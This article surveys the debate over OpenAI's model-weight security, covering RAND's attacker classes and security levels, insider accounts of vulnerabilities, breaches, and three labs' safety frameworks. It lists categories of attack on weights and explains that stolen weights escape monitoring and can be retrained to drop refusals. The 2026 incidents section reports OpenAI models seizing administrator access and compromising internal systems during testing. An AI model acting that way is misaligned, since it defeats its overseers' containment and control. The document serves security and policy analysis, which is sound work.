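# The outside debate over the security of OpenAI's model weights

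## What weight theft is and how RAND grades defences against it

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. Together with the architecture, the structure that engineers fix before training, they make up the finished model. The weights of a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the most capable models of its time) can take up terabytes. Weight theft, or exfiltration, means copying the weights out of the developer's systems without permission. Since 2024, security researchers, consultants, former employees and policy institutes have argued over whether OpenAI could stop a capable state from stealing its weights.

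OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, keeps its strongest models closed. Customers send requests to its servers and receive answers, but don't get the weights. In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, but Fortune (2025) reported that the architecture, training data and methods behind its most advanced models remained "tightly under wraps".

### Why a copy is worth stealing

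Someone who steals a frontier model's weights avoids the cost of training the model and pays only to run it, which is far cheaper. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American non-profit research organisation RAND (2024), supplies much of the vocabulary of this debate. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

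The thief still needs computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. The architecture is easier to steal than the weights because it is far smaller, many more employees have to know it, and an engineer can memorise it. A thief might also infer it from the structure of the weights. Sella Nevo, the RAND report's lead author, said in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024) that the thief would also need some skill in machine learning. Nevo called all of this "fairly small potatoes" compared with the effort of producing the weights.

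Anyone who holds a copy of the weights can also escape the developer's controls. The developer monitors for misuse on its own servers, so it can't monitor a copy running elsewhere, and further training can remove the refusals it trained into the model. OpenAI has acknowledged that it can't add safeguards to the weights it deliberately released or revoke access to them. The same is true of stolen weights.

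A stolen model becomes outdated, but Nevo said this matters more to some thieves than to others. A state competing for economic advantage would see newer models overtake the one it stole, though it might still be years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Someone who wants to use a dangerous model to do harm loses nothing when a better one appears a few months later.

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), compared weights with the techniques and know-how behind a model, which are also worth stealing. A weight file gives "immediate, deployable capability", whereas a good technique can improve every later model its holder trains, so some techniques are more valuable strategically than any single model. But techniques are harder to guard because they are spread across documents, conversations and people's heads. RAND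 began with weights because they can be kept in a few guarded places, their size makes bulk copying easier to notice, and most work with a model does not require anyone to read the whole file.

RAND counted one known leak of a leading model, arguably two: Meta's Llama in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. Neither leak is much evidence about state-level theft. According to Nevo, Meta was giving Llama to almost anyone who asked and planned to release it anyway, and Mistral's chief executive said the company had been distributing its model quite openly to clients.

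### How RAND built its scale

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts. Eighteen worked or had worked at frontier AI companies: eight senior security staff, six other senior staff and four independent AI experts who had previously worked at one. Only six, all national security personnel specialising in information security, came from government, where direct knowledge of state operations is presumably greatest. The other eight were six prominent experts from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats.

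With these experts the researchers first defined five operational capacities, OC1 to OC5, which are classes of attacking operation ranked by resources and skill. Each class has all the abilities of the classes below it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted the definitions unchanged in 2026:

| Class | Typical attackers | People and time | Budget for one operation | Level meant to hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
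| OC1 | Amateurs, untargeted attacks | One person with limited expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies; also insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | Up to $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state services | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | SL4 |
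| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | SL5 |

The third row groups insiders with crime syndicates, although an employee who turns thief has much less money and hacking skill than a syndicate and starts with legitimate access. RAND put them together because defending against either takes a similar investment. It estimated that the most capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5.

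Next came a list of 38 attack vectors, meaning distinct routes by which an attacker could get closer to the weights. They fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials
- undermining the access control system itself
- bypassing the primary security system altogether
- AI-specific attacks
- nontrivial access to data or networks
- unauthorised physical access to systems
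- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence

An attack vector was listed if there was evidence that it had been used successfully in the real world, if most of the experts who commented on it judged it new but likely, or if several experts said it had been used in cases that never became public.

The experts then estimated how feasible each vector was for each class, on a scale of 1 to 5. In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a score of 1 means a single operation has up to a 20 percent chance of success. Each further point raises that range by 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80 percent. A successful operation makes progress towards the weights but may still be several steps short of obtaining them.

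As a starting point, RAND placed the defence against each vector in the lowest security level whose matching attackers scored above 1. For example, if a vector scored 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5 across the five classes, the measures against it would first appear at SL3. The researchers then adjusted the levels over several rounds with the experts, partly to add backup layers in case a first defence fails.

In RAND's published table, amateurs score above 1 on 10 of the 38 vectors, OC2 on 15, OC3 on 29, OC4 on 37 and OC5 on all of them. Nine vectors are out of reach for everyone below OC4, though RAND's text gives the number as eight. A crime syndicate or an insider (OC3) can try most of what a state can, but the state is much more likely to succeed. OC3 has the top score of 5 on only two vectors, compared with nine for OC4 and twenty for OC5.

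These numbers are rounded expert judgements from 2024. Most experts commented on a minority of the vectors, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of figures. RAND described the result as a conceptual "center of mass", not an average. The experts' opinions were close on OC1 to OC3 and much further apart on OC4 and OC5. Nevo said in the Rodriguez and Harris interview that analysts see tens of thousands of examples a year for the lower classes, but that there is "huge uncertainty" about the highest.

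RAND's scores probably overstate an attacker's chances against a company that has spent heavily on security, because RAND assumed the victim was an average technology company with defences at about SL1. But many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public, so any estimate based on detected cases will be too low. Repeated attempts also raise an attacker's chances. An attack with a 10 percent chance of success scores 1, but ten independent attempts would succeed at least once about 65 percent of the time.

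### The five security levels

SL1 describes a system that can likely stop amateurs. A company at this level limits and logs access to sensitive files, encrypts the weights as best it can, requires a second proof of identity at login and relies on commercial cloud providers' security. RAND considered these measures enough against only the most trivial attackers.

SL2 should likely thwart most professional opportunists. It consists mainly of good industry practice applied everywhere. Staff keep the weights on servers and never on laptops, guards control the data centres, the company logs every sensitive interaction and tracks each copy of the weights, and outside reviewers test the defences. SL2's threat model leaves out insiders, whom RAND ranked among the biggest risks to a system that meets only SL2.

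SL3 is the first level meant to withstand insiders, crime syndicates and industrial spies. Its designers must assume that the attacker already has unexpected access or knows a zero-day, a software flaw that its maker has not yet discovered or fixed. The company therefore gives fewer people access to the weights and makes those who keep it work through a software interface that hinders copying. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. SL3 also requires an insider-threat programme, decoys that expose intruders, an elite outside team of mock attackers, and two independent layers of security for the whole system.

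Nevo gave a calculation to show how quickly small doubts about employees add up as more of them get access. Suppose 50 employees can read the full weights and the chief executive is 98 percent sure that each one won't steal them. If those risks are independent, the chance that none of the 50 does is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36 percent. The 98 percent figure is hypothetical. Some of RAND's experts insisted on reducing access to the low tens of people, while others thought that unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

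SL4 should likely thwart most standard operations by leading state services. At this level, the company isolates the stored weights, and hardware caps the rate at which data can leave. Once confidential computing is available, the company also uses it to protect data inside the chip during processing. In mid-2024 RAND judged the technology not yet ready for production. The company occasionally tests employees' integrity, vets its investors, and puts preventing leaks ahead of other goals. The number of independent layers rises to four.

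SL5 offers the weakest assurance of the five levels, since RAND asks only for a plausible claim that the system would stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states. Except in production use, the weights stay on a network with no connection to the outside world. Everyone who enters is supervised, and software and hardware come only from the company itself or from extremely reliable suppliers. Protection has eight independent layers and matches what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence.

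### What changes between SL3 and the top two levels

At SL3, a company can still rely on well-made software. At SL4 it can no longer rely on software or general-purpose hardware, and has to build its critical protections into specialised hardware, which may mean redesigning data centres. This is because a state can send people as well as code, intercept communications, break the law without fear of arrest, and stockpile zero-days. Three layers of defence can hold against an attacker with one or two zero-days, but Nevo argued that they do much less against one with 50 or 100, who may have a way through each layer.

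RAND expected SL4 to require sacrificing significantly more productivity and convenience than the levels below it. Its experts disagreed most about the measures that would do the most harm to productivity, collaboration and company culture. Their views of SL4 and SL5 ranged from the belief that SL3 measures would stop any attacker to the belief that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nevo thought the record disproves the claim that standard industry practice is enough against states, but that people who consider defence hopeless also overstate their case, because states are known to have wanted some secrets and failed to get them.

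RAND judged SL5 "currently not possible". A commercial model has to answer customers over the internet, and RAND did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. It called for research into tamper-resistant devices that would hold the weights and expose only a narrow interface for running the model. It also expected that companies would need help from the national security community and that some of the work would take years. In a later essay for the Institute for Progress, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo wrote that there was still no facility that could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against such a state. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) has since set out draft requirements for the level.

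### No official grade for OpenAI

The report's seven chapters do not assign a security level to any named company. They mention OpenAI as the maker of GPT-4 and as one of the companies with a published safety framework. About existing defences, RAND wrote only that many organisations, including some outside frontier AI, had already put many of the listed measures in place, especially at the lower levels. It warned that the benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and that judging which real systems meet them is difficult and even controversial.

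Any level attributed to OpenAI, including those that later entered the debate, is therefore an outsider's estimate. Outsiders usually have to make these estimates without knowing how many people can read the weights or how many copies exist, and a company has good security reasons not to publish either number.

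## What insiders and known incidents show about OpenAI

Outsiders who estimate how well OpenAI protects its weights rely mostly on people who have worked at AI companies and on the few break-ins that have become public. Much of the testimony comes through Gladstone AI, an American consultancy that advises the US government on AI and national security. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, the brothers who run it, have published two reports on the subject.

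### The 2024 inquiry for the State Department

The US State Department commissioned the first report, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024). It draws on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people from governments, cloud providers, AI safety organisations and the frontier AI companies. The executive summary describes a risk that poor security could let someone steal the most advanced systems from their American developers and use them against the United States.

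According to a report quoted in TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, from March 2024, many technical employees privately judged their companies' security too weak to resist a sustained campaign by a sophisticated attacker. Its authors added that, without government support, attempts to copy models would probably succeed, "if they have not already". They had spoken to OpenAI employees, but the published excerpts named neither the speakers nor their companies.

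The claim later became firmer. In June 2024 Edouard Harris told The Washington Times (2024) that what American companies develop "is just being stolen on a routine basis". By April 2025 the brothers were writing that insiders in the first inquiry had told them states regularly stole the weights of leading models. They gave no company, model, date or method for the thefts. They also repeated a researcher's account of a running joke among colleagues, who called their employer "the leading Chinese AI lab" because China was probably spying on all of its work. The joke suggests that staff suspected spying, but it isn't evidence that they knew of a theft.

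The State Department did not adopt the findings. The report's title page says that its views are not those of the department or the US government. The department told The Washington Times that Gladstone's work was one of many sources it might consult, and that people in AI disagreed about how urgent the risks were. To protect its sources, Gladstone refused to tell the newspaper which company had which problem. OpenAI did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment.

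### Two flaws that a former researcher described

Harris and Harris returned to the subject in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), after a year of interviews with more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former state hackers, data centre builders, and researchers and executives at AI companies. The brothers redacted parts of the published text. Their most specific evidence about OpenAI comes from one unnamed former researcher at the company.

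The researcher claimed to have known of several critical vulnerabilities. One let users take actions, which the brothers redacted, including granting access to the weights of OpenAI's most valuable model. Red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, had discovered another. OpenAI's internal documentation and Slack channels recorded it, but nobody had dealt with it. The researcher believed it would have let any employee copy weights off the company's servers undetected.

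Together, the flaws gave an attacker a way to reach the weights and steal them. The researcher told the brothers that security teams and management were warned about the flaws but left them unaddressed for months. The researcher did not know whether OpenAI had ever fixed them.

If the account is accurate, OpenAI was for a time vulnerable to theft by its own employees, the insiders whom RAND's SL3 is meant to stop. Nevo's point about small doubts adding up would then have applied to the whole staff. A state can also pressure an employee who would not otherwise steal. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that China's security services do this through people's relatives and property in China.

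The researcher did not report that anyone had used either flaw. The brothers reasoned that if they had heard about the flaws, China probably had too, but this is a guess, since a former employee may confide in a sympathetic interviewer without a foreign intelligence service finding out. The brothers also gave no dates, so the flaws could have been several years old by 2025. Other specialists can't judge how serious the first flaw was because of the redactions.

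*Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, Perrigo's article in TIME, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson's response. The spokesperson said it was "not entirely clear what these claims refer to", but that they "appear outdated" and did not reflect current practice, and that OpenAI had a rigorous security programme overseen by a board committee. In these remarks, the spokesperson neither denied that the flaws had existed nor said whether or when OpenAI had fixed them. Harris and Harris acknowledged that several researchers had told them security at frontier companies had "improved somewhat" over the previous year, but they still considered it "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks".

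William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, had made a similar claim seven months earlier. He testified to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 17 September 2024 that for long periods, vulnerabilities would have let him or hundreds of other engineers get past access controls and steal the company's most advanced systems, including GPT-4.

Saunders's testimony carries more weight than an anonymous interview because he spoke publicly and had worked at the company during the period he described. But it is less detailed, and it also describes an opportunity for theft rather than an actual theft. Readers also can't tell whether the testimony is independent of Gladstone's account, because Gladstone's source is anonymous.

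### Leopold Aschenbrenner

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, wrote an internal memo criticising the company's protection of its secrets. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information.

Aschenbrenner and OpenAI disagree about why he was fired. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024 that the supposed leak was a brainstorming document on safety and security that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback, and that OpenAI had earlier formally warned him for sending the memo to board members. OpenAI told The New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that it disagreed with his description of its security. The dispute is weak evidence of how good that security was, because a company can fire a critic fairly or unfairly whether or not the criticism is correct.

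The security chapter of Aschenbrenner's June 2024 essay series, Situational Awareness, describes the leading American AI companies as a group. He wrote that they measured themselves against "random tech startups" and were "barely able to defend against scriptkiddies" (amateurs who run other people's hacking tools). He added that thousands of people across the companies had access to the most important technical secrets, with almost no background checks or limits on sharing information between teams.

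Aschenbrenner argued that stealing GPT-4's weights without the methods behind the model would not help China much, but that losing the weights of a later model that could automate AI research would be disastrous. He thought the methods needed protection first, and predicted that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders have no good way to check the prediction.

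The essay is useful as a former insider's description of a lax working culture. It is weaker evidence about particular defences at OpenAI, because Aschenbrenner seldom distinguished between companies and said he lacked the expertise to say exactly what state-proof security would require. It also quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed, given how easy such spying would be, that China was downloading all American AI research every night.

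### The claim that China has penetrated every company

Harris and Harris similarly declared, near the start of the 2025 report, that all frontier AI companies in the United States are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", referring to the Chinese Communist Party. The published text offers little support for this claim, though a reader might assume it is a finding from the report's more than 100 interviews.

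Its clearest source is one unnamed former defence official with long counterintelligence experience, who told the brothers that the companies were almost certainly severely penetrated. They did not publish any case the official had relied on. A former OpenAI researcher also told them that the company's leaders "know the CCP has probably penetrated them", but said this was a guess about what the leaders thought.

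The brothers also listed some public cases. Chinese hackers had sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees, a former Google engineer had taken AI trade secrets, and hackers working for the Chinese state had obtained a cryptographic key from Microsoft. None of these cases involved the theft of OpenAI's weights, but they show that the Chinese state and Chinese companies want such material and sometimes get it.

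"Penetrated" is also vague. It could mean that a foreign service has an informant on the staff, that it can read some employees' messages, or that it has copied a model. Harris and Harris advised readers to assume that the Chinese government already knows every American company's algorithmic secrets, arguing that such secrets are easy to steal. That assumption may be prudent for someone designing defences, but it doesn't establish that a theft took place, and it concerns techniques more than weights.

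Two of the brothers' other reports come closer to describing a theft. According to Perrigo, national security officials and data centre operators told them that attackers had stolen intellectual property from a top US technology company's AI data centre. A former senior intelligence official also told them that China had acquired unpublished research from Google. The first account does not identify the company or what the attackers took, the second is not about OpenAI, and no public evidence corroborates either.

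Some penetration of OpenAI is still plausible. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, pointed out to TIME that criminal gangs had hacked the chipmaker Nvidia and obtained intellectual property. China's intelligence services are far more capable than they are. Allen's argument is about what China could do, so it would hold even if no spy had yet entered OpenAI.

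### The 2023 breach

One outsider is known to have stolen technical information from OpenAI, a hacker who entered its internal messaging system in early 2023 and took details about the design of its AI technology. CryptoSlate recounted the breach from a New York Times report of 4 July 2024. The Times reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models, so the stolen information did not include the weights.

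OpenAI's executives told employees about the hack at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. OpenAI later told the Times that it had addressed the incident and informed its board.

The breach is uncomfortable for OpenAI whoever the hacker was. Either the hacker lacked a state's resources, as the executives believed, and could still read internal discussions of the company's technology, or a foreign intelligence service read them and the FBI had no chance to investigate. The first public report came nearly fifteen months after the staff meeting.

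### Tighter controls and a cut to the insider-risk team

OpenAI changed its security after these complaints. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025) summarised a July 2025 Financial Times report based on unnamed sources close to the company. According to the report, OpenAI had divided its work into "tents", so that only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. It had used this system for its o1 model. Staff needed fingerprint scans to enter sensitive areas, internal systems blocked internet connections unless someone had approved them, and part of the infrastructure had no outside connection.

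OpenAI had also hired Dane Stuckey, formerly head of security at the software company Palantir, as chief information security officer. Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the National Security Agency, had joined its board. The changes reportedly sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, allegedly with the help of distillation (training a model on another model's outputs).

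Several of these steps resemble RAND's recommendations for protecting weights. One employee complained that at first "you either had everything or nothing", which suggests that the steps also affected daily work. But the reports don't establish whether the weights were on the isolated part of the infrastructure, or how many people could still read them.

But in the same year, OpenAI dismissed some members of its insider-risk team, whose job was to keep weights and other secrets from leaving the company. Zafar's *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* attributes the news to The Information. OpenAI confirmed the cuts and said it had to adapt to a wider range of threats as it grew.

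RAND includes an insider-threat programme among the requirements for SL3, so the team's work matters, but the dismissals alone don't show that protection got worse. OpenAI may have reassigned the work or replaced staff whose skills no longer fitted, and the number who left is not public. OpenAI confirmed the dismissals, but the reports of tighter controls come from anonymous sources.

### Incidents in 2026

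In May 2026 attackers compromised TanStack, a widely used collection of open-source software, and used it to reach two OpenAI employees' devices. Developments Today's *OpenAI says TanStack attack reached two employee devices* reported OpenAI's finding that the attackers had entered a limited set of code repositories and taken some credentials, but no other information or code. The theft was small by OpenAI's account, but it shows how attackers can get inside a company through a supplier that many companies trust.

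OpenAI's models gained administrator-level access to part of the company's research infrastructure during testing in July 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledged that the models had compromised internal systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, which summarised the company's technical report, did not say whether any weights had been exposed.

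Outside experts interviewed for the Fortune article *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) criticised OpenAI after the incident. They argued that the models had probably reached the highest risk level in OpenAI's own safety framework. OpenAI did not say directly whether they had, and promised a review with external advisers. None of these experts drew a conclusion about theft by states. The incident shows that controls inside the company could fail against a skilled attacker, but the models were already running on OpenAI's systems, while a foreign intelligence service would first have to gain access to them.

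Other reports from 2026 are easy to mistake for thefts of weights:

- Hackers stole private data from Mercor, a company that supplies training data to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CAIS's *AISN 71 cyberattacks and datacenter moratorium bill*, a newsletter of the Center for AI Safety. They took a supplier's data, not a model.
- In September someone used Anthropic's model Claude to break into ChatGPT. Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, reported that this was part of a bug-hunting programme, in which hackers look for flaws so that a company can fix them.
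- The same month OpenAI announced that it had disrupted a distillation campaign. It linked part of the campaign to people associated with the Chinese company Moonshot AI, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, noted that it offered no hard evidence. Distillation can copy some of a model's abilities without its weights.

### Why the lack of a known theft proves little

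As of early December 2026, no theft of OpenAI's weights had been publicly confirmed, but a theft might not come to light. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing for anyone to notice. The former researcher in Gladstone's account believed that an employee could have copied the weights undetected. A company that finds a breach may also keep quiet, as OpenAI did in 2023. RAND's national security experts said that most of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

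A state also has good reasons to hide what it has stolen. Edouard Harris told The Washington Times a second-hand story about a security official at an unnamed AI company who was not worried about Chinese theft, because no model resembling the company's work had appeared in China. That reasoning is mistaken, because a foreign service could run a stolen model for its own purposes, or let its engineers learn from it, without releasing a copy that the owner would recognise.

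The lack of reported thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks there is a 30 percent chance that a state has stolen OpenAI's weights, and that nine out of ten such thefts would stay secret. After hearing of no theft, that person should still put the chance at about 28 percent. The lack of reports doesn't support Gladstone's claims either, since we would also expect no reports if no theft had happened.

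### The ratings reported in December 2026

Some reviewers have rated the companies' defences rather than looked for past thefts. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) cited two people familiar with the matter who placed both companies at or just below SL3. *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gave the same rating, while *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) put both below SL3. Earlier that year, the newsletter writer attacksurfaceai had judged in *Closing the AI Security Gap* that frontier AI companies in general were at about SL3.

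Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official who has studied both companies' security, agreed on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, thought the companies could do much more and that the government should require it.

Anthropic disputed the description of the reviews and said RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Faisal did not report whether the reviewers had seen more of OpenAI's systems. Reuters could not verify the Financial Times report, and OpenAI did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. If the rating is right, OpenAI could not count on stopping even a standard operation by a leading state service.

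## What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind say they will protect against

All three companies publish a safety framework, a policy on which safeguards they apply as their models reach dangerous capabilities. Each company has put its name to its framework, so outsiders can hold it to what it says, which they can't do with anonymous testimony. The frameworks are weaker as evidence of how good the defences are, because a company may protect its weights well without publishing much about it, or may miss an exact target it has published.

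### OpenAI's requirements for High models

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) bases a model's security requirements on its capabilities. OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as High if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It counts as Critical if it creates an unprecedented risk, for example by finding and exploiting zero-days in many well-defended systems without human help.

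Models rated High must have the security practices in appendix C.3 of OpenAI's framework. Staff log in from company-managed devices with a second proof of identity, and can access only what their jobs require. OpenAI encrypts data, divides its networks, keeps security staff on call around the clock and wants more than one person to approve changes to critical infrastructure. Outside auditors check the controls regularly. OpenAI has promised to publish summaries of their findings, which would help outsiders more than the list of practices does.

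OpenAI wrote that it "will require" these practices, but it put them in an appendix of "illustrative" safeguards that it said was not a definitive list.

OpenAI also described its aim very broadly, saying the practices are designed to protect against "external and internal adversaries", which could mean anyone from an amateur hacker to a foreign intelligence service. It aligned the practices with general security standards, among them ISO 27001, SOC 2 and the US government's FedRAMP. Audits against these standards can show that a company runs a proper security programme, but unlike RAND's levels, the standards don't rank defences by the class of attacker they should stop.

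OpenAI had not yet written a security standard for Critical models. Its rule was to stop developing any such model until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet such a standard.

### The Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, is the document with which the company answers new laws in California and the European Union. It supplements the Preparedness Framework, which remains in force, and it is more specific about weights. OpenAI said it:

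- encrypts weights in storage and in transit, and monitors them continuously
- requires approval from more than one person for access, and logs that access in detail
- limits how fast authorised staff can draw on model parameters through an interface
- screens and trains employees and contractors, and watches for unusual activity
- runs models in sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) that restrict outgoing connections by default
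- has its controls tested by internal and external assessors, including mock attackers

Several of these controls, such as approval by multiple people and an interface that hinders copying, match what RAND asks for at SL3. That is consistent with the reported December 2026 rating of OpenAI at or just below SL3. But the list alone can't establish a level, because OpenAI did not publish how many people can approve access, how many independent layers an intruder would have to defeat or how low the rate limit is. A limit that let a terabyte out in a week would do little to stop an intruder who could wait that long.

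OpenAI again named no class of outside attacker. It described one set of controls for all the models covered, although the same document sorts cyber, biological and other dangers into numbered tiers. OpenAI links stronger security to more dangerous models in the Preparedness Framework, not in this document.

### The rules OpenAI added for Astra

The missing standard for Critical models became a practical problem in August 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The company said it was introducing stronger weight protection and encryption, isolated testing environments and tighter limits on network access. It paused work on Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements.

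OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail eleven days later. Any workload that runs code written by a model now needed a stronger sandbox. OpenAI had designed its network controls so that breaking into one workload or supporting service would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. It had also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and reduced the number of accounts with permanent privileges. The strictest rules applied to Astra and to all cyber-related work, but OpenAI had yet to move many Astra workloads to compliant systems.

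OpenAI wrote these rules mainly to contain its own models after the July incident. They should also hinder human thieves, because an intruder who has taken over one machine faces the same barriers. But a design that withstands one break-in may not stop a state with many zero-days. The new monitoring covers only what models do, including whether they steal data, so it doesn't replace monitoring of employees or outside intruders.

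Whether OpenAI followed its halt rule is debatable. It paused some of Astra's development but continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August, once new requirements were in place. It confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical and released the model two days later. OpenAI could argue that the August measures were the specification its rule required. But its August and September announcements contain no security standard for Critical models comparable to appendix C.3, so outsiders have nothing to check the measures against.

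Theft is also missing from the main argument for releasing Astra. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI identified two routes to severe cyber harm that it had to guard against: malicious people using the model, and the model taking unauthorised actions. Most of the safeguards it described work only while Astra runs under OpenAI's control. In a set of tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests, up from 59 percent for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but a thief who stole the weights could remove those refusals.

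OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, partly fills this gap. OpenAI wrote that it had encrypted Astra's checkpoints, the saved copies of a model, and tightened access to them. It also reported "dedicated detections and controls" against the exfiltration of weights, and an insider-risk programme. OpenAI had made cuts to its insider-risk team in 2025, but by its own account it still had such a programme in September 2026. The section on security controls doesn't specify the programme's size or which attackers the controls should stop.

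OpenAI's newest overview, *Managing frontier AI risk*, dates from 18 November 2026. Its sections cover how the company contains models during research, tests and monitors them internally, prevents misuse after release, and responds to incidents, but none is devoted to the theft of weights. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* reported that OpenAI now monitors its models in most internal and external uses, and that the July incident had shown that isolated computing environments alone could not contain highly capable models.

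### Anthropic's exceptions

Anthropic has said much more explicitly which attackers it expects to stop. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorts safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The company applied the third level, ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

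Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard is meant to protect against criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies, most employees and state programmes that attack many targets indiscriminately. It does not cover states that single out Anthropic, for instance with new combinations of attacks or by recruiting an insider, or the few private groups with comparable resources. Anthropic said it had put more than 100 security controls in place, including two-person approval for access to weights and limits on how fast data can leave its systems.

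Anthropic narrowed the standard eight days before activating it. Version 2.2 of the policy also excluded "sophisticated insiders", meaning employees who have, or can request, lasting access to the systems that process the weights, and who are therefore best placed to steal them. RAND's SL3 is meant to protect against insiders, so Anthropic's standard is weaker than SL3 in this respect.

Anthropic's 2025 policy required at least ASL-4 security, the next level, for a model that could dramatically speed up AI research. Anthropic described this level as protection against theft by state-level adversaries. To comply, the company would have to hold such a model back until the defences were ready. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, lists conditions for halting development among the features that such policies share.

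Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, kept the ASL-3 protections but dropped the company's unilateral commitments to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic moved more ambitious security into research and public goals, which it said were not hard commitments. This greatly weakened the promise of state-level protection, because Anthropic was no longer committed to pausing if it could not provide that protection.

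### Google DeepMind's RAND levels

Google DeepMind is the only one of the three to build its framework around RAND's scale. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025, recommends a level for each dangerous capability:

- SL2 for models that give serious help with mass-casualty weapons, with cyberattacks or with harmful manipulation
- SL3 for models that substantially accelerate AI research
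- SL4 for models that could fully automate the work of a team of AI researchers

The order reflects a judgement about which thefts would be worst. A model that helps terrorists gets protection only against professional opportunists, while one that can do AI research gets protection against standard state operations. This makes some sense if the main fear is that a rival state will use a stolen model to build better ones. But a crime syndicate or a disgruntled employee could steal a model guarded at SL2 and pass it to a terrorist group, so the order makes less sense for biological weapons.

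The levels are recommendations for the whole field, and Google DeepMind has argued that one company's security benefits society much less if others don't match it. An attacker who can't steal one company's model may steal a similar one elsewhere. The argument is sound, but it also gives every company a reason to wait for the others.

### The three standards side by side

| Question | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
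|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | Preparedness Framework, April 2025; Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026; rules for Astra, August 2026 | Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2, May 2025, and 3.0, February 2026 | Frontier Safety Framework, third version, September 2025 |
| Attackers covered | "External and internal adversaries", without classes | Criminals, terrorists, corporate spies, most employees, indiscriminate state campaigns | Those that the recommended RAND level should stop |
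| Attackers excluded | None named | States that target Anthropic; insiders with lasting access to systems that process weights | None named, but SL2 leaves out insiders and crime syndicates |
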